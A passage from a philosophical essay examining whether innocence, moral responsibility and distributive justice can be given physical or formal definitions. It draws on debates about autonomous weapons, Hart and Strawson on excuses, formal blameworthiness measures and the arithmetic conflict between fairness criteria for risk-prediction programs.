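Testing people twice helps if the two tests make independent mistakes. A second test of the same accuracy would then reduce the 680 people to about 180 combatants and 25 civilians. But a man carrying a long spade who looks armed on one camera will probably look armed on the next.

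The result also depends heavily on where the device operates. If half of the 10,000 people were combatants, the same test would flag 4,750 combatants and 250 civilians. So "reliable correlation" can mean either that the device's verdict is strongly correlated with being a combatant, which is true in both districts, or that the verdict is a good enough reason to shoot someone, which is clearly false in the first.

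### Judgement and context

Miller's point about discretionary judgement is most convincing for proportionality, the principle that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. According to Sparrow, a soldier would have to consider, among other things, what destroying the target would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it, and whether there will be another chance. It is hard to imagine a formula that gives the right weight to all of these.

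Judging whether a man has surrendered requires working out what he is doing and what he means by it, but not weighing his life against anything. A robot could also hold its fire in every doubtful case, as soldiers are legally required to do, but it would first have to identify those cases. If a man surrenders in a way the designers did not think of, the robot may classify him as an ordinary target without registering any doubt.

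Interdependence is a less serious obstacle than it looks. The principle of discrimination forbids soldiers to target civilians or put them at unnecessary risk, and judging which risks are unnecessary requires knowing what is militarily necessary. Miller gives the example of bombing from the air, which may kill more civilians in today's battle than taking the ground on foot, but may also win the battle more decisively and so save civilians in later ones. He concludes that a separate, precise rule for discrimination would not work.

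Jackson's network definition, which defines moral terms all together, is designed for this kind of interdependence. Two unknowns in a pair of equations depend on each other, yet each can have a definite value. So interdependence does not by itself prevent anyone from defining the principles, as long as they define them all at once. Miller might answer that an algorithm may not be able to express this particular interdependence, which is a better point. A network definition works only if non-moral facts fix enough of the theory. Military necessity means necessity for winning, and as Miller says, the people fighting a war, unlike chess players, do not fully settle what winning would be until they are some way into it.

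The problem may not affect the rule about bipeds. That rule stands in for a ban on *intentionally* killing the innocent, and Miller grants in a footnote that this ban is arguably independent of the other principles. He says the concession makes no difference to his argument, but it seems to mean that someone could look for a proxy for the ban without first defining necessity or proportionality.

His remaining obstacles are about context. For instance, permissive rules of engagement may help a platoon win firefights while the government is trying to keep losses low enough for a lasting peace. A robot with a rule for firefights has no information about the peace, but a private in a trench may not have much either. Armies deal with this by letting commanders, who know more, decide where and when the private may shoot, and they could restrict a robot in the same way.

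This works less well if something changes after the robot has set out, such as a ceasefire being announced. According to Sparrow, armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep operating when communications fail, or when a submarine must stay out of contact to avoid being found. In those conditions, a commander could not recall the weapon if circumstances changed. Miller would prohibit weapons that no human can override once they are active, but he thinks some weapons with an override may be acceptable under strict conditions.

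The objection from generality is a strong one against physical definitions, but it has little force against proxies. Miller observes that fairness requires different things of teachers and police officers, and that proportionate force means something different for police in peacetime than for soldiers in battle. A physical definition of fairness would have to cover all such cases, but a rule for one minefield or one stretch of sea does not have to work anywhere else. Miller concludes that robots are limited to specialised tasks in narrow domains, which still allows for proxies in those domains.

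### Does irreducibility rule out a reliable proxy?

Beyond the five obstacles, Miller infers from irreducibility that there is probably no robust correlation at all. The earlier spam filter example shows that this does not follow, as does Miller's own example of uniforms. A successful reduction would not guarantee a usable proxy either. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends entirely on its chemistry, but no simple rule about colour or shape separates poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and people die every year from relying on such rules.

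A premise closer to shapelessness would support Miller better. If innocent people had nothing in common that we could state in non-moral terms, a sign's past success would give us less reason to trust it in an unfamiliar case. But shapelessness is a thesis about all possible cases, so it could be true even if some physical sign worked very well among the few thousand people in a particular valley this year.

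Miller also points out that nobody has found a robust correlation despite strenuous efforts. This is some evidence that no sign of innocence works everywhere. It is not evidence against local signs, and the example of uniforms gives us good reason to believe that those exist.

Miller's best arguments hardly depend on the premise that moral concepts are irreducible. Even if innocence turned out to be a complicated physical property, terrorists would still change their clothes, and the people who fight wars would still be vague about what counts as winning. A reductionist such as Jackson could accept every practical difficulty that Miller describes.

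### Arkin's robots and Heller's soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed robots that obey the laws of war by checking each action against a list of constraints. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he describes an "ethical governor", a program that can block a robot's plan to fire before it reaches the weapon. Some of the constraints are prohibitions taken from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. Others are obligations from the mission's orders. The robot may fire only if firing would break no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The program also estimates the damage to the surroundings and searches for a way to attack that would cause less.

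Sparrow summarises why Arkin expects such robots to do better than soldiers. They could take greater risks to be sure of a target, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys one. They would have better sensors and no fear or anger, and they could combine information from many sources more quickly. Arkin compares them with how soldiers actually behave, citing a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had hit civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily.

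The governor can enforce a ban on shooting civilians only if another part of the program has already classified somebody as a civilian, and that part needs a physical proxy for innocence. Miller objects that the researchers would have to interpret the moral principles and devise the proxies themselves, so an apparently scientific project would depend on their own moral judgements. This is true, but the problem is hardly unique to robots, since whoever writes rules of engagement for human soldiers also has to interpret the principles.

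Sparrow thinks Arkin underestimates how hard the classification is. A weapon meant to target armed men would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and would also have to find and count the unarmed people nearby, including children. Machine perception has improved a great deal since 2016, so telling a rifle from an umbrella is probably less of a problem now. Sparrow's other examples do not depend on perception. A disused tank may be in a playground for children to climb on, and armed peacekeepers may be in the same town as the enemy. A sharper image of the tank would not help, because what matters is how people are using it.

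Still, Sparrow concedes more to Arkin than many critics do. He agrees that confining autonomous weapons to narrow domains may make it much easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. He doubts that using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, will be ethical in the foreseeable future. But he finds that no objection about discrimination rules out their ethical use in certain roles against particular kinds of target. The arithmetic of rare targets supports both conclusions, since a test with a small error rate will flag many civilians in a crowded city but almost none in a part of the ocean where every submarine is a warship.

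Sparrow still favours a ban. Drawing on Nagel, he argues that killing people with autonomous weapons fails to respect their humanity, however accurate the weapons are. He admits that the strongest form of this argument requires us to think of the robot as the killer. If the killers are the people who sent it, whether they show disrespect depends partly on convention, as it does with other ways of treating an enemy. Convention may still matter a good deal, but it is a weaker basis for a ban than some campaigners would like.

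In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international law, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a kind of soldier who does not exist, one who sees what is there, reasons calmly about it and acts accordingly. Decades of psychological research suggest that people in danger see what they expect to see, and that fear, anger and exhaustion distort their decisions. Miller contrasts robots with competent and responsible soldiers who make objectively correct judgements at least a good deal of the time. Heller's challenge to this view is fair, because the strength of the contrast depends on how often soldiers judge correctly.

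The device should be compared with real soldiers, and the same arithmetic applies to them. If frightened men at a checkpoint were right about 90 per cent of combatants and 90 per cent of civilians, they would flag 180 combatants and 980 civilians in the district described earlier. The device would do better, flagging 490 civilians, but most of the people it flagged would still be civilians, so a weapon can be more accurate than soldiers and still be too inaccurate to use.

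Average accuracy may not be the only thing to compare, either. Soldiers tend to make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a weapon has the same weaknesses, so an enemy who finds one can exploit it wherever the weapon is in use. Sparrow adds that Arkin's standard, under which robots are acceptable as long as they do better than people, assumes a controversial moral theory because it judges robots only by their results. Many philosophers think that the ban on killing the innocent is not about results alone.

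### Target profiles and the treaty talks

Existing weapons already use physical descriptions, called target profiles, in place of the legal categories. Article 36's example of the landmine shows that a profile can describe only what the weapon can sense, so it will cover some things the designers did not want to attack.

A narrower profile reduces this problem, but the weapon will then miss more of its intended targets, because their readings may differ slightly from the expected ones. Suppose a weapon attacks anything with the heat of a vehicle engine, and a commander wants to use it against armoured vehicles. The danger to civilians depends on how many cars are in the area, so she cannot judge whether the attack is lawful unless she knows that cars also match the profile. Article 36 doubts that any profile could pick out enemy combatants among civilians, since a person can become or stop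 being a combatant without looking any different. Officials may still be tempted to rely on crude signs. According to Article 36, some people suggested counting any man of military age as a combatant when assessing American drone strikes.

Some people have proposed adding a list of exceptions, so that a weapon would attack anything that matched its profile unless it also detected, say, an ambulance. This would probably save some lives. But the law tells soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian unless they have evidence to the contrary, and a weapon with such a list would reverse that presumption. A civilian who matched the profile would be spared only if he also looked the way the designers expected civilians to look. Article 36 has a similar worry about keeping people out of the area where a weapon operates, which is one way to create Sparrow's restricted domains. If somebody wanders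 in, the army may expect him to prove that he is not a target, even though the burden of proof should be on the army.

Countries have been discussing rules for these weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 a group of experts from the member states adopted a report affirming the need for human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says Russia, the United States and others weakened the report, and that the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability or reliability. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop an international instrument within two years. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous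 weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

The ICRC (2026) wants any treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a school becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it or plan to. Under such a treaty, nobody would need to describe innocent people physically for a weapon to use. Designers would still need physical descriptions of tanks and missiles, which have characteristic shapes and temperatures and, unlike people, cannot decide to surrender, although the crew inside a tank may.

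## Responsibility: formal definitions and the problem of excuses

On McMahan's view of war, people are innocent if they are not morally responsible for an unjust threat, so a physical definition of that kind of innocence would also require a physical definition of responsibility. This is hard even for very simple acts. Suppose a man's boot comes down on somebody's hand and breaks it. Someone may have pushed him, or a bully may have forced him to stamp. He may have thought there was only grass under the tarpaulin he stepped on, or he may have wanted to break the hand. The boot could follow the same path each time, but most people would blame him fully only if he did it deliberately and freely.

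A wider shot would show the push, and a microphone might pick up the threat, but neither would show what he believed was under the tarpaulin. Explaining how a person's state of mind relates to a record of his movements is a problem for psychology, and if beliefs and intentions depend entirely on the brain, a detailed enough physical record might solve it. There is a second gap, between his state of mind and blame, because two people might agree about everything the man believed, wanted and feared, and still disagree about whether the threat of losing his job would excuse him. Only this second gap bears on whether moral concepts are irreducible, so the fact that cameras can't film intentions is not evidence either way.

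The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, mentions the rough generalisation that a man can control himself in front of an open till but not when he finds his wife with a lover. If a man killed in that state of mind, the defence of provocation allowed an English jury to convict him of manslaughter instead of murder. In 2009 Parliament decided that infidelity could not by itself support such a defence. The change reflected a new view of how much a jealous husband's anger excused, not a discovery that such men were calmer than people had thought.

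### Hart's "unless"

Hart argued in 1949 that the concept of an action for which somebody is responsible has no necessary and sufficient conditions. He based this on a comparison with contracts, which *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2016) quotes. A law student learns that a contract requires at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance and, in English law, "consideration", meaning that each side gives or promises something in return. According to Hart, she does not fully understand what a contract is until she also learns what can follow the word "unless". For example, the contract may fail if one side deceived the other. Hart called such concepts defeasible, because they apply by default unless one of an open-ended list of exceptions holds.

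Hart thought that actions work the same way. If we see Smith's hand strike a woman, we say that he hit her. We may take this back or qualify it on learning that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, that she was about to attack him, that a bully forced him or that he is mad. What we saw still happened, so Hart concluded that "He hit her" was not just a description of it but also a way of holding Smith responsible, much as a judge does in giving a verdict.

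Geach's *Ascriptivism* (1960) attacks the claim that saying someone acted on purpose holds them responsible rather than describes what they did, using the same objection he raised against expressivism. Someone who says "If Smith hit her on purpose, he should apologise" is not holding anybody responsible, yet "hit her on purpose" means the same there as in a plain accusation. Geach also thought that this kind of theory relied on too few examples. People do hundreds of things intentionally, such as buttering toast, and it would be absurdly solemn to talk about imputing them to anyone.

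One of Geach's stories distinguishes voluntariness from blame. In a community that punished even accidental killing with death, a man fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck. When the dead man's brother demanded the culprit's life, the chief made the culprit stand under the tree and invited the brother to climb up and fall on him. The brother declined. He may still have thought that the culprit ought to die, but he evidently knew the difference between falling on someone deliberately and falling by accident. If Geach is right, people who agree about which acts are voluntary can still disagree completely about which ones deserve punishment.

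Hart accepted Geach's criticism and disowned the essay. Duarte d'Almeida thinks Hart was wrong to disown it on those grounds. Geach's objection shows that we cannot infer what a sentence means from what people use it to do, but Hart's argument started from defeasibility, which the objection doesn't address. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, adds that even the critics found defeasibility the most agreeable part of the essay.

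### Does an open-ended list prevent a definition?

Defeasibility is a weaker obstacle to reduction than it may seem. A match lights when somebody strikes it, unless it is wet, in a vacuum or covered in wax, and nobody has ever written down all the exceptions. But lighting a match is still a physical process, and chemistry explains why each exception belongs on the list. If something similarly explains why each excuse counts as one, we can define a responsible person as one who did the act and had no excuse. That would be a necessary and sufficient condition even if lawyers kept finding new examples. If nothing explains this, nobody could ever finish the definition.

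Defeasible concepts differ from others in how people use them. A judge can treat a contract as valid if nobody mentions fraud, without first requiring proof that there was none. But this is a rule about who has to prove what, and it could exist even if the list of exceptions were short and complete.

Hart's list of excuses in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* includes unconsciousness, mistakes about physical consequences, threats and some kinds of mental disease. He says the list is "not meant to be complete" only because he leaves the details to the criminal law, so the remark does not show that a complete list is impossible. He also reports disagreement. For example, many people accept that somebody can know what he is doing, control his muscles and still be unable to resist an urge, but many of them accept this only if he also has recognisable symptoms of illness.

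The law prefers excuses that are easy to prove. According to Hart, it is fairly simple to show that a man had no control over his muscles, harder to show that he did not know a gun was loaded, and much harder to show that he had lost his self-control. The law's list of excuses therefore depends partly on what courts can find out, and even a complete list would be an unreliable guide to which excuses are morally good.

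### Resentment and responsiveness to reasons

P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* suggests what excuses might have in common. If someone accidentally treads on a man's hand while helping him, it may hurt as much as if an enemy had done it out of contempt, but the man will not feel the same resentment. Strawson thinks resentment is a reaction to other people's ill will or indifference. Excuses such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative" work because they show that the person who caused the injury may have had all the goodwill we demand of him.

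Someone who makes a plea such as "He's only a child", by contrast, is asking us to stop seeing the person as someone to resent at all, and to think instead about how to manage, treat or train him. Strawson calls this the objective attitude, and remarks that we can fight with someone we see this way but cannot quarrel with him.

This gives the list of excuses a principle, so we can recognise excuses that aren't yet on it. If a rescuer had to break a climber's hand to free him from under a boulder, we could see without a precedent that she bore him no ill will. But the principle is partly moral, rather than physical or purely psychological, because it depends on how much regard people may demand from each other. That varies with the relationship. For example, a man might reasonably resent his wife for forgetting his birthday, but it would be unreasonable to resent his dentist for the same thing.

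A definition of responsibility in terms of resentment must also specify whose resentment counts. The brother in Geach's story presumably resented a man who had merely fallen out of a tree, and that man would have been responsible if attracting resentment were enough. Strawson avoids this result by asking when resentment is natural, reasonable or appropriate, but "reasonable" and "appropriate" are evaluative words.

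John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), agree that responsible people are suitable targets for attitudes such as resentment, but try to explain what makes somebody suitable. Roughly, the person must have acted from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. The process must enable the person to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. There must also be at least some circumstances in which the person would act on a good reason to do otherwise. A thief who would leave the goods alone if a guard were watching meets this last condition, but somebody with a compulsion to steal may not.

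Fischer and Ravizza focus on the process that actually produced the act because of a kind of example Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Jones poisons Smith for reasons of his own. Unknown to Jones, Black also wanted Smith dead, and would have made Jones kill him some other way if Jones had not used the poison. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet most people hold him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza can explain why, since Black never interfered and Jones's own deliberation was responsive to reasons.

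Responsiveness depends on what a person would do in other circumstances, so a record of a single movement cannot show it. Psychologists could test for much of it, however, which makes the account more promising for a reductionist than Strawson's. It is still hard to state without moral terms, because the person has to recognise *moral* reasons and because we have to decide how much responsiveness is enough. Alfred Mele objected that a man might be so afraid of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding, yet would leave the house if it were on fire. He responds to one very strong reason, but it would be harsh to blame him for staying at home. Fischer and Ravizza could raise the threshold, but they would then need to say how far, which is very close to asking how much fear is enough to excuse someone.

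### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to define responsibility precisely enough for a program to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with a model of the situation, which consists of a set of variables and equations stating how some of them depend on others. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome if changing it would change the outcome, either as things are or after a few changes to other variables. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed, the event's degree of responsibility is:

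1 / (*k* + 1)

Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose eleven people vote and Mr B wins 6–5. If any one of his six supporters had voted the other way, he would have lost, so *k* is 0 and each of the six has degree 1. The five who voted against him have degree 0. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before any given supporter's vote became critical. So *k* is 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

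These numbers measure how close each person came to deciding the result, and Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The numbers are not shares of responsibility, since they add up to 6 in the close vote and to 11/6 in the unanimous one. The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each member of a 100–99 majority, though any of the hundred might object that others voted the same way.

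Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as her average degree of responsibility across the situations she considered possible beforehand, weighted by how likely she thought each one. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. They know that only one rifle has a live bullet, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet is responsible to degree 1 and the others to degree 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

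Degree of blame takes account of ignorance, but only after somebody decides what kind of ignorance counts. A doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies of a side effect the doctor had never heard of. Relative to what he believed, his degree of blame is 0. If the side effect was well documented, a lawyer may argue for using the beliefs he *should* have had, which would make his degree of blame high. The formula is the same in both cases, but which beliefs to put into it depends on what doctors owe their patients.

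The choice of model also affects the degree of responsibility, though not always for moral reasons. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model records only who threw, each has degree 1/2, because each throw becomes critical only if the other person does not throw. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy has degree 1 and Billy 0. Suzy's degree returns to 1/2 if the modeller refuses to consider the possibility of Billy throwing and missing. The richer model describes what happened more accurately, and whether to consider a miss seems to depend on how good Billy's aim is.

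*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) has a similar example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first voter can split his votes 500–500, the second voter would decide the result in that case, so the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the first has to cast all his votes together, the second can never make a difference, so his degree is 0. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the underlying definition of a cause to other frameworks, but somebody still has to describe how things could have gone otherwise.

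Some disagreements between these degrees of responsibility and the law do look moral. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it, each has degree 1/2 and might seem to owe $50. But Chockler and Halpern note that in American law a second wrongdoer does not necessarily reduce the first one's responsibility, and that the owner may be able to recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy is broke. The lawyers have taken a view about who should bear the loss when one wrongdoer can't pay, rather than made a mistake about causation.

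### Blameworthiness and the cost of doing otherwise

Chockler and Halpern do not claim to have defined moral responsibility. They say that Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to judge whether he acted wrongly we would have to consider his alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the alternatives and what they would have cost. Let *a* be what the person did, *a′* something else he could have done, and φ the bad outcome. The first step is to work out how much more likely *a* made the outcome, using the probabilities before he acted:

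δ = max(0, Pr(φ if he does *a*) − Pr(φ if he does *a′*))

The next step is to reduce this number if the alternative would have cost him more. If *c*(*a*) and *c*(*a′*) are the expected costs, his blameworthiness relative to *a′* is:

δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

The agent's overall blameworthiness for φ is the highest figure that any alternative yields. *N* can be any number greater than the highest cost among the alternatives, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include costs because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so he did nothing and Tom died. Bob's choice made a difference of 1, the maximum, to the probability of Tom's death, but we do not usually blame people for refusing to give up their lives to save someone else.

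To apply the definition to the man with the boot, suppose that in the mistaken case he thought there was a 2 per cent chance that a hand was under the tarpaulin. In the coerced case he knew he would break the hand, but refusing would have left him 50 units worse off. In the deliberate case he could have kept his foot still without any loss.

| Case | δ | Blameworthiness if *N* = 60 | Blameworthiness if *N* = 500 |
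|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed (no alternative) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistaken | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Coerced | 1 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Deliberate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The definition usefully separates cases that might look identical on film, but only because it takes the man's state of mind, including his probabilities and costs, as given. To assign blame, we also have to choose *N*, and depending on that choice, the coerced man is either mostly excused or nearly as blameworthy as the deliberate one. No measurement of his body or mind would reveal the right value. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect *N* to depend on the situation.

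A reductionist could answer that we can find *N* by asking many people about cases like Bob's and choosing the value that best fits their answers. But this would tell us only what people *call* blameworthy. If most of them were too hard on cowards, the fitted value of *N* would be wrong. The reductionist might then say that the right value is the one that mature folk morality would settle on. But this reply assumes Jackson and Pettit's theory and gives no new reason to believe it.

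Applying the formal definitions requires other moral judgements too. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is unlikely to hit anyone, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that we clearly should not use his estimate of the risk. They also say that whether a man acting at gunpoint intended his action depends on which options we list for him. He intended it if the list includes refusing and dying; otherwise he had no choice.

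Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention needs information about moral opinion. In one example, a person can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin her new shoes, save only George, or do nothing. She saves George. We would like to say that she meant to spare her shoes, but if we compare her choice only with doing nothing, the definition implies that she meant only to save George. To get the right answer, they add whatever society regards as the "moral" choice to the comparison. What society regards as moral is a descriptive fact, so the definition isn't circular, but a program would need a record of people's moral views before it could work out what she intended.

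The definition also has some results that are hard to accept. It makes someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think diverting it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that others might prefer the word "responsible" here. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce a man's heart at exactly the same moment. Neither could have prevented his death, but each is clearly responsible for it. If each was certain that the other would shoot, δ is 0 for both, and so is their blameworthiness.

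Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result for Frankfurt's Jones, as long as Black was certain to succeed. They compare Jones to a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. The result seems right for the voter but not for the poisoner. Their best defence is that Jones still intended to kill, since they treat intention as a separate part of moral responsibility. However, they do not say how to combine the two parts.

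Beckers deals with the assassins by asking whether a person could have made the outcome less likely and, if not, whether he could at least have made it less likely that he would be the one to cause it. But Beckers assumes that an AI system has control over whatever it does when its program runs correctly, so his definition does not explain control, as Fischer and Ravizza tried to. It also leaves out blame, which he says would have to be defined partly by whether the outcome was good or bad, and that is itself a moral question.

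### Groups and juries

The choice of definition matters more for groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each justifiably believed that the others would overfish anyway, each is nearly blameless, because given that belief his own restraint would probably have made no difference. Yet together they could easily have prevented the collapse.

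*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that Friedenberg and Halpern's 2019 solution was to use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. Each member's share is the average difference they make when they join the group, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one by one. Applied directly to the votes, this method would give each voter a share of 1/11 for an 11–0 result and each member of the majority a share of 1/6 for a 6–5 result.

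Shares of this kind always add up to the blame of the whole group, so a murderer can reduce his share by recruiting accomplices. The tort rule about multiple wrongdoers doesn't allow this. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses a different test. Roughly, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have ensured a different one. By that test, nobody is responsible for an 11–0 vote. The responsibility of each voter in an 11–0 vote might therefore be 1/6, 1/11 or zero, depending on the definition, and the mathematics is correct in each case. To choose between these numbers, we have to know what we want them for, such as dividing a bill or deciding whom to punish.

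Experiments can show which definition comes closest to ordinary judgements. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility match, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. But people also respond to things that the degrees leave out. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compared cases in which a human and an AI swapped the roles of instructor and executor. In one comparison, average blame was 87 for the instructor and 47 for the executor in one arrangement, and 57 and 87 in the other. Participants' judgements about what would have happened otherwise did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, so a measure based only on those judgements would miss most of the change in blame.

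*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested a psychological theory on mock jurors. The theory predicts blame from whether someone caused the harm, intended it, had an obligation to prevent it and could have prevented it. It reliably predicted how jurors would rank two parties who differed in these respects, but the results only weakly supported its prediction that parties who were alike in these respects would be assigned similar amounts of fault. Even if the theory predicted every verdict, it would not reduce blame to something non-moral, because one of its inputs is whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm.

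## Justice: fairness formulas and why they conflict

A complete list of what everyone in a country owns would not show whether they own it justly, since some of them might have stolen it. In *Distributive Justice*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) calls a principle a "time-slice principle" if it makes the justice of a distribution depend only on what such a list contains. If Ann has ten coins and Bob has five, a time-slice principle implies that it would be equally just for Bob to have ten and Ann five. Nozick thinks most people would not accept such a principle as the whole truth about justice. For instance, a socialist who holds that workers are entitled to what they produce would not be satisfied if workers and owners of capital had each other's rightful shares, even though the sizes of the shares were right.

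On a historical principle, it also matters how people came to have what they have. Nozick's own theory is historical. In a wholly just world, he says, a person would be entitled to something only if she had justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or had received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. (In the actual world, a further principle is needed to correct past injustices.) No snapshot of who has what can settle whether these conditions hold. The distribution would be the same if a thief's victims had given him everything he took, but because they didn't, he is not entitled to it.

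Nozick also calls a principle "patterned" if people's shares have to vary with some natural dimension, such as need or merit. This overlaps with the other distinction, because distribution by moral merit is patterned but also depends on what people did in the past. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, observes that by the end of Nozick's discussion the two categories have become at least three and are hard to keep separate.

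Nozick's best-known argument against patterns starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. A million people buy tickets to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, knowing that 25 cents of each ticket's price goes to him, and he ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. If the original shares were just and people gave up part of theirs voluntarily, Nozick can't see what would make the result unjust. An egalitarian could answer that the original shares never included an unlimited right to make one man rich, or that great wealth gives Chamberlain power over people who never bought a ticket. Theft is better evidence that the justice of a distribution depends on its history, since egalitarians object to stealing too.

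### Does adding the history give a definition?

Jackson could accept all this, because the non-moral facts on which justice supervenes can include the past, as they must for the counterfeit dollar. His enormous description could therefore contain the full history of who did what. Nozick remarks that for any set of holdings someone can construct an artificial dimension that varies with it, and he has no general test for which dimensions are natural. Jackson's description looks like such an artificial dimension.

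A short historical definition would be more interesting, and Nozick's theory seems to have the right structure for one. It can define entitlement without circularity even if theft means taking something without the consent of the person entitled to it. Whether a taking today is theft depends on who was entitled to the thing yesterday, which depends on the day before, and so on until the chain ends with somebody who took possession of unowned land.

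However, the rules for the first step and for each later one still need a descriptive statement, and Nozick doesn't supply one. He mentions voluntary exchange, gifts and fraud, and says he will not formulate the "complicated truth" about acquiring things. "Voluntary" is especially difficult to define descriptively. A man who sells his farm cheaply because a neighbour threatens to burn it down does not sell it voluntarily. If the neighbour only threatens to stop lending him a tractor, he probably does. In both cases he sells to avoid a loss, and the main difference seems to be that the neighbour has a right to stop lending the tractor but not to burn down the farm. Adding the history therefore brings more relevant facts into the definition but doesn't remove the moral words.

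### Three criteria for a fair prediction

Computer scientists have tried to define a smaller part of justice, fairness in predictions about people. Some American courts use programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and banks use similar ones to predict who will repay a loan. The proposed criteria compare the predictions with what people later did, and require some figure to be the same for two groups, such as men and women. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), in the 1960s and 1970s researchers who studied educational and employment tests proposed several such criteria and showed that they could not all be met at once.

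Suppose that a program labels each defendant high or low risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, discusses three figures that might have to be equal:

- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program labelled high risk.
- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend but whom the program labelled low risk.

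Each inequality would give somebody a reasonable complaint. If the predictive values differ, a judge who takes the label at face value will be too harsh on one group. If the false positive rates differ, people who will not reoffend are more likely to be wrongly labelled in one group than in the other. If the false negative rates differ, the program is more lenient towards one group's reoffenders. None of the three definitions contains a moral word, and all are sharp enough for a programmer to use. They are descriptive rather than physical, since reoffending depends on laws and courts.

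### Why the criteria conflict

Simple arithmetic prevents all three figures from being equal in most real cases. Take a group of *N* people, a share *p* of whom will reoffend. This share is the group's base rate. The program correctly labels *Np*(1 − FNR) of them high risk. Since correct labels make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one. The number of people with a wrong high-risk label is therefore:

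*Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

All of them belong to the *N*(1 − *p*) people who will not reoffend. Dividing by that number gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is the earlier formula for the share of flagged people who really are combatants, rearranged. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the first term differs and the other two do not, so the false positive rates must differ. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2:

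| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the program catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly labelled high risk in the first group as in the second. The designers could equalise these false positive rates by wrongly labelling another 120 people in the second group, but this would help nobody in the first. A high-risk label would then be right 80 per cent of the time in the first group and 50 per cent in the second. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never wrongly labels anyone high risk.

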